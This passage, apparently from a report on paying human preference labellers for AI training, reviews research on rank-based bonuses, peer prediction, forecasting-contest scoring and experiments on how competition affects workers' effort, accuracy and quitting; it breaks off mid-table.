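Forecasting contests have the same problem. Organisers commonly score each forecast by its squared distance from the outcome and give the prize to the forecaster with the lowest total. This scoring method encourages honesty in people who want the best expected score, but Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in 2007 that it fails to do so when people want to win (recounted in *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

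Srinivasan and colleagues give an example with a single question. All the forecasters make similar predictions, but the outcome is hard to predict and will probably land far from all of them. If all 50 forecasters are honest, each wins 2% of the time. A forecaster who instead reports a number just above everyone else's wins whenever the outcome lands above the group, which is nearly half the time. Noise also helps weak forecasters, because their scattered predictions are more likely to include the one closest to a surprising outcome.

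The paper traces the problem to noise in the outcomes, not to competition itself. It proves that if the organiser can score forecasts against the true underlying value, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes, among other conditions, normally distributed errors and no strong prior belief. For a yes-or-no event, the true value is its probability. A forecaster who gives a 6% chance to an event whose real chance is 5% has done well, but gets a terrible score against the outcome if the event happens.

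An expert's verdict on a close comparison is similarly noisy. If 60% of careful people prefer answer A, a single expert will choose B fairly often, and an honest labeller who chose A will then lose a point. An employer could reduce the noise by averaging several experts' verdicts, but this would cost more.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose a cheaper reference: the average prediction of a forecaster's most accurate rivals, typically the top 5%. They tested their scoring method, WOMAC, on past contests, including one in which 1,683 people answered 50 questions. A forecaster's WOMAC score on some questions predicted their accuracy on other questions better than the usual score did. These tests couldn't show whether the method makes people more honest, because the forecasters had competed under other rules.

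WOMAC would be harder to use for preference labels. It uses outcomes to identify the most accurate forecasters, which keeps the competition from becoming a contest to guess what others will predict. Preference labels have no later event to check, so an employer would have to choose the reference group using gold questions or expert verdicts.

### Ranking by agreement

Without such an outside check, the simplest method is to rank labellers by how often they agree with one another. Suppose a labeller prefers answer B but expects 70% of colleagues to choose A. The labeller then expects to match a randomly chosen colleague 30% of the time by reporting B and 70% of the time by reporting A, so the labeller should report A. If everyone reasons this way, the data records what labellers think is popular, and the minority view disappears. A piece rate for each match would also reward reporting the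 expected majority answer, but a ranking with valuable prizes may strengthen the incentive.

Peer prediction is meant to reward informative answers without an answer key. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's version, a labeller gains a point for agreeing with a colleague on the same comparison and loses a point if their answers to two different comparisons match. If the software randomly places the two answers on the left and right, careful labellers might agree 71% of the time on the same comparison and 50% on different ones, for an average score of 0.21. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer agrees 50% of the time in both cases and scores zero on average.

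More elaborate versions use mutual information, which measures how much one person's answers reveal about another's. Zhang and Schoenebeck compare a labeller's actual pattern of matches with another person to the pattern expected if their answers were unrelated, and give a higher score when the two patterns differ more.

These methods can catch random clicking but not a shortcut that everyone shares. If all the labellers always choose the longer answer, they agree 100% of the time on the same comparison and still about 50% on different ones. Their average score is 0.50, more than double the score for careful reading. A labeller who knows that their taste is unusual can also still improve their score by reporting the popular choice instead of their own.

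### A tournament designed to keep answers honest

Zhang and Schoenebeck make the fullest argument for ranking labellers. They accept that a tournament can reward dishonesty and propose a remedy. The employer scores each worker using gold questions or peer prediction, adds a random number to each score, and pays by rank. The employer draws each worker's random number separately, from a distribution with an average of zero.

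Adding noise to a fair measure removes most of the advantage of gambling. When every score already contains a large random part, a strategy that adds a little more variance hardly changes a worker's chance of an extreme result, but it still lowers their average score. Zhang and Schoenebeck prove that with enough noise, honest reporting becomes each worker's best choice in a winner-take-all tournament if the others are honest. The proof requires a measure that already gives honesty the highest expected score. Noise can't fix a ranking based on simple agreement, where reporting the popular answer raises a worker's average score.

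Gold questions can fail this requirement too. Zhang and Schoenebeck note that accuracy scores may reward misreporting when workers have more possible answers than the answer key does. If labellers use a six-step scale but the gold answer records only which response is better, they may have no reason to report honestly how strongly they prefer one response.

The researchers found that noise with about five times the standard deviation of the original scores was enough in many of their simulations. Close preference comparisons may need more, because honesty has only a small advantage there. In the example with 50 labellers and one prize, noise five times as large as the spread of honest scores cuts the gambler's chance of winning from 14% to about 2.3%, still slightly better than the honest labeller's 2%. The noise has to be about ten times the spread before the honest labeller has the better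 chance.

This much noise also weakens the reward for care. At ten times the original spread, extra care improves a labeller's chance of winning by only about a tenth as much, so the employer would need a prize gap about ten times as large to get the same effort. Paying bonuses for more places makes gambling less attractive, so the employer needs less noise. Zhang and Schoenebeck expect that paying many places will usually suit crowd work anyway, because workers tend to dislike risk and a little extra effort rarely makes labelling much more tiring.

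The savings over linear pay in their simulations already account for this noise. For most measures, over a wide range of effort levels, ranked pay cost close to the minimum possible, which is the cost of the workers' effort. Linear pay cost hundreds or thousands of times that minimum for measures whose scores had no lower limit.

A threshold bonus would also avoid paying everyone for the part of the score that takes no effort. Zhang and Schoenebeck suggest that adding noise could keep answers honest under a threshold bonus too, but they did not simulate one.

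The simulations were based on two crowd-work datasets. In one, 18 people graded how easily chemists could make each of 100 compounds. In the other, 110 workers classified the sentiment of 300 tweets, producing 6,000 labels. Zhang and Schoenebeck used these data to estimate how often a worker making full effort gives each answer, and assumed that a worker making no effort answers at random. Every item had a correct answer, unlike preference comparisons on which careful people disagree.

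Each simulated worker chose one rule for turning opinions into answers and applied it to every item, so no worker could answer easy items honestly and hard ones strategically. The researchers tested many such rules, in which workers replaced one answer with another half the time, but acknowledge that some untested strategy might succeed. Workers also could not know that their taste was unusual or rely on a shared shortcut such as length.

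Zhang and Schoenebeck did not test whether real people would accept the scheme, and experience with forecasting contests gives some reason to doubt that they would. Witkowski and colleagues proposed a contest that encourages honesty by running a separate lottery on each event, and Frongillo and colleagues designed another that adds noise to the choice of winner. As far as Srinivasan and colleagues know, no significant contest has used either design, partly because organisers don't want chance to decide the result. Labellers who need the money might object even more strongly to losing a bonus because of a random number.

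The model also gives every worker a fixed batch of 100 items. Workers can choose how carefully to read the items but can't label more of them, so the savings come from paying less for careful, honest work at a fixed speed. An employer who also wants higher throughput would have to include the number of labels in the ranking and again decide how much weight to give to care.

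## Laboratory and workplace experiments on tournaments

Theory alone can't predict how labellers would respond to a rank-based bonus, because that depends on facts such as how much care people give up to finish one more item. Experiments with other kinds of work give some idea. Most took place in university laboratories, where researchers can assign people to pay schemes at random and check every answer. A few involved factory workers or sales staff.

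### Average effort and how much it varies

Bull, Schotter and Weigelt (1987) ran an early test of the Lazear–Rosen model in *Tournaments and Piece Rates*. Participants chose a number to represent their effort instead of doing actual work, and higher numbers cost them more money. A random number represented luck. Some participants competed in pairs for a prize, while others earned a piece rate. Average effort was similar under the two schemes, and in the tournaments it was close to the model's prediction. But individual choices varied more in the tournaments.

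Eriksson, Teyssier and Villeval (2006), in *Effort Self-Selection and the Efficiency of Tournaments*, used a very similar design with 120 students in Lyon, who each played 20 rounds. Students chose an effort e from 0 to 100, which cost them e²/150 points, and luck raised or lowered their output by up to 40. The piece rate paid 0.52 points per unit of output, on top of a fixed 45 points. In the tournament, the winner received 96 points and the loser 45. With a prize gap of 51 and g(0) equal to 1/80, one more unit of effort in the tournament is worth about 0.64 points under Lazear and Rosen's equation. The predicted effort is therefore 48, compared with 39 under the piece rate.

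Half of the students had no choice of scheme. Their effort averaged 53.3 in the tournament and 46.5 under the piece rate. The tournament also paid more for each extra unit of effort, so the difference doesn't show that competition itself is the better motivator. The difference was smaller than the model predicts and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for repeated choices by the same people and for personal characteristics such as age and attitude to risk.

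The spread of effort differed more clearly. Its variance was 652 in the tournament and 369 under the piece rate, or standard deviations of about 26 and 19. Of the 30 students in the tournament, nine averaged about 75 and three averaged less than eight. If labellers reacted in the same way, the average would not show that some were exhausting themselves and others had given up.

Much of this spread seems to arise because it is hard to guess what a rival will do. In earlier work, the spread shrank when participants played against a computer that always chose the same, known effort. Telling people what their human rival had done in previous rounds did not reduce it.

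The other 60 students in Lyon could choose between the tournament and the piece rate before every round. The variance of effort in the tournament fell to 258, close to the 228 under the piece rate, and average effort rose to 61.6. Students who disliked risk entered the tournament less often. An employer who let labellers opt into a contest would probably get steadier effort from those who did.

Experiments with real tasks show a similar pattern. In *Incentive Systems in a Real Effort Experiment*, van Dijk, Sonnemans and van Winden (1998) gave people demanding work on a computer and paid them for individual, team or relative performance. Effort was higher in tournaments than under individual pay, but again more variable. When abilities differed, the less able participants worked very hard and drove up the effort of the others, which is the opposite of what the discouragement effect predicts.

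The size of the gain depends on what the tournament replaces. In the field experiment in *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?*, most workers stayed past the minimum time even without a financial incentive. A tournament prize raised working time and effort by over 80%, but effort was similar when the employer offered a piece rate or a tournament with a smaller prize. Most of the gain therefore came from offering a reward rather than from ranking workers. An employer that moves labellers from hourly pay to a rank-based bonus might see a similar jump and wrongly credit the ranking.

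### Mistakes when a rival is ahead

Few of these experiments measure quality separately from output. *Feedback and Incentives* (Eriksson, Poulsen and Villeval, 2009) measured both. Its 208 students were paired, and each spent 20 minutes adding sets of four two-digit numbers. Under the piece rate, each correct answer earned €0.10. In the tournament, the student in each pair with more correct answers won €17 and the other got nothing, so the expected cost to the employer was about the same. Some students saw their partner's score continuously while they worked, some saw it once at half-time, and others did not see it.

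| Pay, and news of the partner's score | Correct answers | Share of answers wrong | Share wrong, lower scorer in each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate, none | 84.0 | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Piece rate, continuous | 81.5 | 14.0% | 18.9% |
| Tournament, none | 80.3 | 10.7% | 12.5% |
| Tournament, continuous | 76.3 | 13.8% | 20.4% |

Paying by rank didn't significantly change the number of correct answers or mistakes. This agrees with the multitask model, because the ranking counted only correct answers, so students gained nothing by rushing and getting a sum wrong.

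Watching a partner's score increased mistakes under both pay schemes. The leaders kept working and the students behind them almost never gave up, although the researchers had left a newspaper on every desk and theory suggests that a visible gap should make both contestants ease off. The lower scorers in the tournament got more sums wrong when they saw continuous updates on their partner's score, but they did not attempt significantly fewer (about 77, compared with 83 without the updates). Eriksson, Poulsen and Villeval suggest that stress caused the extra mistakes.

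Employers can use rank-based pay and live leaderboards separately. In this experiment, the damage came from displaying the leaderboard. A weekly rank-based bonus might therefore do less harm if the employer announces the results only on Friday than if labellers can follow their rank on screen all week.

The experiment was a weak test of whether tournaments raise output, because the students seem to have been working near their limit. In an extra session with 16 people, doubling the piece rate raised the average score only from 84 to 85.6. Labellers on hourly pay may have much more room to speed up.

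Competition may also change which work people choose to do. In *Competitive Incentives*, Bracha and Fershtman (2012) gave 134 Harvard students ten minutes to work on two tasks, which they could switch between freely. One was finding the missing number in a sequence, which takes thought, and the other was sorting random numbers into odd and even, which mostly takes speed. Under individual pay, students earned $2 for each solved sequence and three cents for each sorted number, with deductions for errors and a small extra payment for doing well at both. In the tournament, pairs of students collected points at the same rates, and the one with more points got $60 and the other $10.

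Competition moved students' effort from the thinking task, solving sequences, to the routine one, sorting numbers. Students in the tournament spent 331 seconds on sequences, compared with 381 under individual pay, and solved 72% of those they tried instead of 79%. They sorted numbers slightly faster, but not significantly so. Their total points were almost the same as under individual pay.

Bracha and Fershtman found that this shift was not a sensible way to win, since the best number of sequences to attempt was about 7.8 for someone trying to win the tournament and 7.7 for someone trying to maximise individual pay. They argue instead that competitive pressure makes thinking harder. In the tournament, the success rate fell from 77.5% in the first seven minutes to 57.9% in the last three, while under individual pay it stayed at about 77%.

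The overall fall in the success rate is less certain than the shift in time. It is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, and it narrowly misses significance in the regression that controls for age and gender. Women's success rate fell from 80% to 67%, while men's did not fall. Students in the top half by total score did as well as the top half under individual pay, but the bottom half solved only 58% of their sequences, compared with 72% under individual pay.

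If pressure does reduce accuracy, rank-based bonuses could lower label quality even when the ranking gives full weight to careful work. The multitask model has no such effect, because people in it become careless only when carelessness benefits them. The shift towards routine work would also matter on a platform that lets labellers pick their own items, because they might leave long or difficult comparisons until last, or to someone else.

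Bracha and Fershtman also ran an experiment on risk with 50 people. Each chose between a certain 22 and an even chance of 35 or 10. When the numbers were dollars, 24% took the gamble. When they were points in a head-to-head contest for $40, 68% did. Each player had a 50% chance of winning the contest whatever either player chose, so ranking removed the usual reason for avoiding risk but gave no reason to seek it.

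### Factory workers and students

In *Invoking Social Comparison to Improve Performance by Ranking Employees*, Cadsby, Song and colleagues compared telling people their rank with paying them by rank. They recruited 340 employees of three manufacturing companies in Zhejiang, China, and 220 students from the same region. Participants added sets of five two-digit numbers in eight three-minute rounds. The first two and last two rounds each paid a fixed ¥6, with no ranking. Conditions in the middle four rounds differed between groups.

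Under rank pay, the best of 20 factory workers earned ¥11.70 for a round, and each lower place earned ¥0.60 less, down to ¥0.30 for the last, so workers at every rank could earn more by moving up. Cadsby and colleagues chose this scale because a single large prize may discourage people who have little chance of winning it, and they cite an experiment by Freeman and Gelber (2010) as evidence that several prizes can motivate better than one. *Strive to be First or Avoid Being Last* (2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which effort was highest when people had a reason both to come first and to avoid coming last, particularly in larger groups. Effort varied least when they only had to avoid last place.

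The table gives the average increase in correct answers per round from the first two rounds to the middle four. Students solved roughly 12 sums a round and factory workers about seven.

| Conditions in the middle rounds | Students | Factory workers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay, no ranking | +0.61 | +0.63 |
| Fixed pay, each person told their rank privately | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| Fixed pay, ranks read out to everyone | +1.31 | +0.67 |
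| Pay by rank, told privately | +0.99 | +0.64 |
| Pay by rank, read out to everyone | +1.98 | +0.71 |

Practice alone explains the improvement in the first row. Paying factory workers by rank added at most 0.08 sums a round to that, and the margin of error makes an average gain of more than about 7% unlikely. Students improved most when the researchers paid them by rank and announced the results. They gained about 1.4 sums more than practice would explain, but much of that gain also appeared when ranks were public and pay was fixed, and each rank-pay result for students comes from a single class of 30.

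Responses differed from the average depending on attitude to risk, which Cadsby and colleagues measured by offering participants a choice of lotteries. Factory workers willing to take risks improved when they learned their rank, while more cautious ones improved less or not at all. Even among the risk-takers, also paying them by rank made no significant difference. The factory workers were more cautious on average than the students, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups. A student experiment could therefore overstate how much ordinary labellers would respond.

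A session lasted little over an hour and paid more than a factory worker's daily wage, so small stakes don't obviously explain the weak response. Boredom may explain it better. Participants had nothing to do except add numbers, so even those on fixed pay kept going. Cadsby and colleagues cite other experiments in which incentives had stronger effects once people had an alternative, such as browsing the internet. Labellers working at home always have one, so the experiment may understate how much a bonus would raise their throughput.

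The researchers measured performance only by correct answers, so their results can't show whether anyone worked faster but less accurately. The Lyon experiment with sums remains better evidence on that question, even though all its participants were students.

### Shops, sales floors and teams

Over longer periods, telling people their rank can lower their performance. *Rankings and Social Tournaments* (Barankay, 2011) summarises an experiment with furniture salespeople who earned commission on their own sales. Those who learned their rank sold over 20% less than those who didn't, although rank had no effect on their pay. Barankay found a similar fall among online workers. Neither experiment tested a rank-based bonus, but any such bonus gives people some information about their rank, which may offset part of the money's effect.

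Studies of other workplaces have found the opposite. Cadsby and colleagues describe a study by Blanes i Vidal and Nossol in which employees on piece rates became more productive after their firm began telling them privately how they ranked. That study relied on a change in the firm's practice instead of random assignment. In an experiment recounted by Barankay, Kosfeld and Neckermann hired students to enter data for three weeks and offered a public but purely symbolic award for the best performance. Output rose by 12%. Barankay suggests the award may simply have made the job more interesting, since the students had only a vague idea of how the winner would be chosen.

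The effect may depend on how people are paid. Cadsby and colleagues report that in a laboratory experiment by Hannan and co-authors, repeatedly telling people during the task how they compared with others improved performance under a piece rate but worsened it in a winner-take-all tournament. This doesn't explain Barankay's result, because the furniture salespeople earned individual commission, which is like a piece rate.

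Tests of actual tournaments between sales staff are rarer. Barankay describes one by Delfgaauw and colleagues, who ran contests among the shops of a clothing chain, some with prizes and some without. The overall effects were weak, but they were stronger in shops where the manager and staff were of the same gender. Because whole shops competed, an employee who worked harder had to share the benefit with colleagues, whereas a labeller competing alone would not.

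Competition also harms cooperation within a team, because people can climb a ranking by holding others back. *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams* (2024) tested this in a laboratory experiment where team members could help or sabotage one another. Competitive bonuses generally produced worse results than non-competitive pay. Larger bonuses did not improve results, because the extra effort was too small to make up for the lost help.

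Labellers who work alone on separate items have little opportunity to sabotage each other. But if they review each other's labels and the reviews count towards the ranking, a labeller could gain a place by marking a rival's good work as bad. The employer would then lose both an accurate label and an accurate measure of quality. Using reviewers who aren't in the same contest would remove this incentive.

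### From sums to AI answers

These tasks resemble preference labelling most closely in the mental work they require. Comparing two long answers takes concentration, as adding numbers or completing a sequence does, so the rise in mistakes under pressure could plausibly carry over. The experiments are less informative about a bonus for finishing the most labels, because none of the studies that recorded errors ranked people on quantity alone. Wrong answers either did not count towards the ranking or lost points. The multitask model predicts the largest loss of care when the ranking leaves out quality.

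Laboratory competitions also differ from labelling work in length. Ten or twenty minutes of competition may produce a burst of effort or nerves that would fade over a six-week contract. That is also too little time for people to tire, learn which items the employer checks, or leave if they are discouraged. The furniture and data-entry experiments lasted longer, but they did not offer money for rank.

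Researchers could repeat the Lyon experiment with preference labels, but mistakes would be much harder to count. In the Lyon tournament, lower scorers' share of wrong answers was about eight percentage points higher with continuous news than without it. Suppose a leaderboard similarly made labellers guess on 8% of the comparisons they would otherwise have judged carefully. Under the agreement formula of Liu and colleagues, their match rate with an expert would fall by 2.6 percentage points on clear comparisons, where 90% of careful people choose the same answer, but by only 0.16 points on close ones, where 60% do. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the expert would have to check about 3,700 clear comparisons from each group, or about 1.5 million close ones.

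Asking labellers some questions again would make the experiment more practical. If careful labellers make the same choice again 68% of the time, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, guessing on 8% of items would lower that rate by about 1.4 points. Roughly 17,000 repeated comparisons per group would be enough to detect this drop, and a large labelling company could collect that many.

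## Experiments that ranked paid online workers

Online workers resemble preference labellers more closely than students in a laboratory do. They work alone, nobody notices if they give up, and they can easily switch to other jobs. Experiments that ranked these workers have variously found much faster work, no change, and a large fall in output. These results can all be true because the experiments compared very different things.

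### Six-minute contests for tagging tweets

Feyisetan and Simperl (2019) ran the closest experiment to a rank-based bonus for labellers, in *Beyond monetary incentives*. They hired workers through CrowdFlower, a marketplace for small online jobs, to mark the names of people, places and organisations in tweets. Each contest began when 100 workers had connected and lasted 380 seconds. Each worker saw ten tweets at a time, and ten new ones replaced them every ten seconds. A leaderboard showed the three rivals just above the worker and the three just below. At the end, the top one, five or ten workers received $0.10 each, depending on the contest, and the rest received nothing.

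The ranking combined quantity with a rough check on quality. Any answer earned a basic score, and an answer that marked the expected number of names in the tweet earned five times as much. In early trials, Feyisetan and Simperl also penalised mistakes, but they dropped the penalties because so many workers left.

The comparison was an earlier study in which people did the same task with no contest or time limit, and everyone who finished received $0.10.

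| | Labels in the period | Seconds per name | Total prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study | 1,062 | 9.70 | none |
| Top worker paid | 1,322 | 4.68 | $0.10 |
| Top 5 paid | 1,502 | 4.65 | $0.50 |
| Top 10 paid | 1,886 | 4.77 | $1.00 |

The contests produced 24%, 41% and 78% more labels than the earlier study, and workers spent about half as long on each name. The leading contestants took 2.69 seconds per name.

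Workers were less accurate than those in the earlier study. The tweets came with trusted answers, so the researchers could measure precision (the share of marked names that were right) and recall (the share of the true names that workers found). The paper's introduction states that the faster pace had no significant effect on quality, but the results section describes a clear loss of accuracy in return for speed. The results section is the better guide because it is based on checking each type of name against the trusted answers.

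These contests collected more labels than the earlier study, but of lower quality, as the claim predicts. Both differences may not be due to ranking alone, because the contests also differed from that study in other ways.

### The clock and the instructions

A worker who kept to the earlier study's pace of 9.70 seconds per name would have finished about one name before the list of tweets changed, so workers were under pressure to hurry whatever the prizes. Time per name also differed by no more than 0.12 seconds across the three kinds of contest, although the number of prizes rose from one to ten. If competition for prizes had set the pace, that tenfold difference should have affected it. The time limit on each list was the same in every contest, and it is the simpler explanation for both the speed and the errors.

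The instructions may have mattered too. Feyisetan's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Addressing Challenges in Gamified Paid Microtask Crowdsourcing Using Furtherance Incentives*, describes the earlier study in more detail. The study had two versions, one with short instructions and one with longer ones that covered difficult cases. The table gives simple averages over the four collections of tweets. F1 combines precision and recall in one score out of 100.

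| Type of name | F1, short instructions | F1, longer instructions | Seconds, short | Seconds, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69.6 | 58.8 | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| Places | 63.9 | 57.0 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| Organisations | 41.8 | 36.9 | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| Other names | 23.3 | 13.4 | 10.2 | 9.5 |

Without a contest or deadline, workers given longer instructions were faster but less accurate on every type of name. Feyisetan suggests the extra guidance made them more confident, so they applied the rules mechanically and paid less attention to context.

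The overall average is 9.70 seconds with short instructions, the same figure that the contest paper uses for comparison, and 8.07 seconds with longer ones. But the contest instructions, as the thesis describes them, covered several of the same difficult cases as the longer version, such as restaurants and museums, names inside other names, and software named after its maker. If the contest workers in effect had the longer instructions, those instructions account for about a third of the apparent gain in speed and could also account for some of the loss of accuracy.

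The scoring rule also rewarded rushing. Suppose a careful worker marks the expected number of names in 80% of tweets. A worker who spends half as long on each tweet earns points faster if they mark the expected number in more than 27.5%. The average tweet contained only about 1.2 names, so marking one name in each would often have matched the expected number. This is the multitask problem again, and a piece rate on the same points would also have caused it.

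Feyisetan and Simperl could have separated these causes by giving another group the same instructions and ten-second lists but a fixed payment for each tweet.

### More prizes and more labels

Comparing the contests with each other avoids most of these problems, because they all used the same timing and scoring. Output was still 43% higher with ten paid places than with one. But the total prize money was also ten times as large, so we can't tell from this comparison whether workers responded to the number of prizes or to the amount of money.

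With more prizes, workers seem to have spent more of the contest tagging, but they did not tag faster. At the average of 5.6 seconds per tweet, a worker who never paused could have finished about 68 tweets in 380 seconds. According to the thesis, which appears to describe the same contests, 80 people labelled anything when only the top worker won a prize, 70 when five did and 86 when ten did. Dividing the paper's totals by these numbers gives about 17, 21 and 22 tweets per active worker, so most people were tagging for only a quarter to a third of the contest. Feyisetan and Simperl instead describe the average per worker as fairly constant and credit the growth to a larger number of active workers, which doesn't fit the fall from 80 to 70.

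In other contests in the thesis, workers had to label at least ten tweets to qualify for a prize. This minimum raised output when one or five places paid. It lowered output sharply when ten places paid, and did so again when Feyisetan repeated the contests. The benefit of paying ten places therefore depended on whether there was a minimum. One worker wrote on a forum that getting into the top ten was "not too difficult", which may have put off the strongest competitors.

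The two accounts also differ on how workers were assigned to contests. The paper describes random assignment, with each worker in only one kind of contest, while the thesis describes a pool of workers who took part in several kinds. If the thesis is right, practice could explain some of the differences between contests.

Accuracy fell as output rose. In the thesis, the average F1 score was highest when only the top worker won a prize. It was lower with five paid places and then stayed level. This is better evidence of a trade-off than the comparison with the earlier study, because every contest used the same timing. The drop is also harder to explain. Careless rushing should have made tagging faster, but workers spent the same time on each name. People who kept going for longer may instead have grown tired, or moved on to tweets they would otherwise have skipped.

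Money can't have been the main attraction. Even a winner earned less than a dollar an hour, and the average prize across all 100 contestants was a cent or less. The top worker labelled most in contests with ten equal prizes, even though finishing first in those paid no more than finishing tenth. Leaderboard status or simple enjoyment explains this better than a $0.10 prize does. One worker posted that they were "hooked" on the contests, and 49 workers rated the experience 3.5 out of 5 on average, although only nine of them had won anything.

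An earlier experiment on the same platform compared an ordinary image-labelling job with a game that offered the same payment but added points, badges and a leaderboard. Players produced 5,708 different labels, compared with 111 from workers in the ordinary job, and accuracy was almost 10% better in the game. The ratio exaggerates the game's effect, because the ordinary job had a fixed number of images and players could carry on after earning their payment. But the extra labels were unpaid and no player earned more for a higher rank, so players did the extra work for fun. A commercial bonus worth tens of dollars would rely on a different motive, and might have stronger effects on both speed and care.

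### Equal pay by piece and by rank

For *How (not) to Incent Crowd Workers* (2015), Straub, Gimpel and colleagues hired 874 workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk for three studies. Workers dragged as many on-screen sliders as they could to the exact midpoint in a limited time. A slider counted only if it was in the right place, so nobody could gain by being careless.

In the first study, 149 workers each did two two-minute rounds. One round paid a piece rate of $0.02 per slider. The other was a tournament that paid $1 for beating an earlier participant's recorded result and nothing for losing. About half the workers started with each scheme. Average earnings were almost equal, at $0.55 under the piece rate and $0.58 in the tournament.

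Workers also finished about the same number of sliders on average, 27.64 under the piece rate and 27.65 in the tournament. Sixty-nine people did better under the piece rate, 63 in the tournament, and 17 did equally well in both. Straub and colleagues concluded that employers should use piece rates for short, simple jobs because they are easier to explain and run.

Lazear and Rosen's tournament theory implies that workers would put in more effort in the tournament than under the piece rate, even though average pay was the same. Workers' results had a standard deviation of about 8.4 sliders. If workers expected a rival drawn at random from people like themselves, one more slider would have raised an average worker's chance of winning by nearly five percentage points. With $1 at stake, that slider would have added almost $0.05 in expected winnings, more than twice the piece rate.

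The averages were probably equal because people were already working about as hard as they could in a two-minute task with a visible timer. Practice raised output by 3.3 sliders between the first and second rounds, so the measure could detect improvement, but practice adds skill rather than effort. Output in this task also responds little to pay, even between piece rates of half a cent and eight cents. The equal averages are therefore weak evidence about labellers on hourly pay, who may have much more effort to spare. They suggest that an employer gains little by replacing a piece rate that already works with a tournament that costs the same.

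### Leaderboards and quitting

In the first study's tournament, workers could not see their rival's score. In the other two studies, Straub and colleagues showed it to some workers and gave everyone a button to quit.

In the second study, 331 participants had three minutes to compete for $1. Some saw only their own score. The others also watched the recorded progress of a weak, mediocre or strong rival, who would finish 27, 47 or 66 sliders. Seeing the mediocre rival cut the odds of completing the task to about a quarter of the odds for people who saw no rival, and seeing the strong rival cut them to about a sixth. Those who saw the weak rival mostly stayed but finished about two fewer sliders. Visible gaps discouraged both people who were ahead and people who were behind, as the theory of unequal contests predicts. Showing a rival's live score reduced output by 2.8 sliders on average, though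 this was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level the researchers had chosen.

The third study, with 394 workers, gave a firmer result. Live scores again reduced output by an average of 2.8 sliders (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 4.6), or about 6% for someone who would otherwise match the mediocre rival's 47. This time some workers saw a rival whose ability matched their own, as measured in a practice round. These workers finished 2.6 fewer sliders than those who saw no rival, and more of them quit, even though a close race should draw the most effort from both sides. Straub and colleagues suggest that people checked the score too often or performed worse under pressure. Grouping workers by ability would not have fixed this leaderboard.

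In the Lyon laboratory experiment, where students did sums, those who were behind almost never quit, unlike the online workers, but they made more mistakes. Straub and colleagues had expected this difference, because quitting is embarrassing in front of an experimenter but not on Mechanical Turk. Quitting is easier for a labelling company to deal with, because the company can see that work is missing, whereas careless labels look like any others.

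Workers in the tweet contests saw a leaderboard too, and at least 85% of them stayed almost to the end. In the thesis, the most workers left when 98% of the time had passed, with less than eight seconds remaining. More than 30% of workers left at that point if only first place paid, and more than 25% if five places did. Workers who leave that late would have produced hardly any more labels. The leaderboard may have helped keep workers from leaving earlier, since it showed only their nearest rivals. Someone in eightieth place could see the worker in seventy-ninth but not how far away the prize was. In the slider tournaments, by contrast, workers saw only the rival they had to beat.

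Feyisetan also used a statistical model to predict which workers were about to quit, based on each worker's output, rank and time spent. Its predictions were correct about 72% of the time. The aim was to offer likely quitters something extra, such as a badge or an easier set of tweets, when it might persuade them to stay.

None of these contests lasted long enough to show whether people would come back. Barankay's online experiment did, although rank had no effect on current or future pay. Workers on Mechanical Turk analysed images for a piece rate, regardless of quality. Barankay told one randomly chosen group how their performance ranked and did not tell the other group.

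Workers who learned their rank were 30% less likely to return, and those who did return were 22% less productive than returning workers in the other group. Together, these figures imply that learning their rank cut the group's later output by about 45%. The second figure is less certain than the first because people chose whether to return. The fall in each remaining person's productivity was larger than 22% if learning their rank made slower workers leave, and smaller if it made faster workers leave.

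Barankay found no sign that only weak workers left. The effect did not vary with a worker's earlier rank, age, or stated interest in knowing their rank. There was some evidence that workers who learned they were in the top ten did not slow down, but they would be a small minority in any workforce of ordinary size.

Such a loss could easily outweigh the gains from a bonus. If ranking drove away 30% of the labellers who would otherwise have returned, the rest would each have to finish 43% more labels to make up for them. The employer could hire replacements, but new labellers need time to learn the guidelines, and a six-week contract leaves little time for that.

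Telling people their rank doesn't always do harm. Barankay cites a review of 131 psychological studies with more than 13,000 participants, in which various kinds of feedback improved performance on average but lowered it in a third of the studies. In a laboratory experiment by Charness and co-authors, people did better when they learned their rank, which again didn't affect their pay. To explain the mixed results, Barankay points to differences in the tasks, the people and the length of the experiments, but doesn't settle which of them matters. One possible reason is that people in a laboratory have to stay until the session ends, so those who rank low may as well try harder, while on Mechanical Turk it may make more sense for low-ranked workers to look for a job they are better at.

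### Cheap labels from unpaid contestants

Rokicki, Chelaru and colleagues (2014), in *Competitive Game Designs for Improving the Cost Effectiveness of Crowdsourcing*, judged contests by what employers got for their money. They varied how the prize money was divided and how much workers could see of their rivals' standing. One design, which Feyisetan and Simperl copied for the tweet contests, showed workers only their nearest rivals. Competition was far cheaper than paying for each task.

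In the tweet contest with ten prizes, 1,886 labels cost $1.00, or about 0.05 cents each. The earlier study paid $0.10 for a job of at least ten tweets, or up to one cent each. Most of the saving came from paying nothing to 90 of the 100 contestants. Because the prize total was fixed, additional labels from losing workers did not increase the employer's costs.

A company that pays its labellers by the hour can't save money this way, because it also pays the losers. A contest without base pay also conflicts with Zhang and Schoenebeck's model, which requires average pay to compensate workers for their effort. People may accept less than that for six minutes of entertainment, but they are unlikely to do so for weeks of reading long answers.

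The same group later organised workers into competing teams, in experiments with more than 1,100 people and 5,400 hours of work. Some workers were assigned to teams at random, others formed their own, and some contests combined team prizes with individual ones. Workers accepted the teams readily, and performance improved substantially. They worked nearly five hours each on average, much longer than in the other contests, so competition can keep online workers going for more than a few minutes.

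Loyalty to team-mates may make up for having to share the reward. Feyisetan and Simperl describe one of their earlier experiments, in which workers labelled in pairs and each could urge the other to continue so that both would be paid. Output rose by 140% compared with working alone, and agreement between labellers rose by 6%. The rise in agreement is less impressive because the partners had to reach a consensus. Requiring consensus on preference labels would remove honest disagreement from the data while making the labels look more reliable.

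### Why the results on throughput differ

| Experiment | Pay for rank | Comparison | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feyisetan and Simperl, tweets | $0.10 each for the top 1, 5 or 10 of 100 | Earlier study with no time limit, everyone paid | 24% to 78% more labels |
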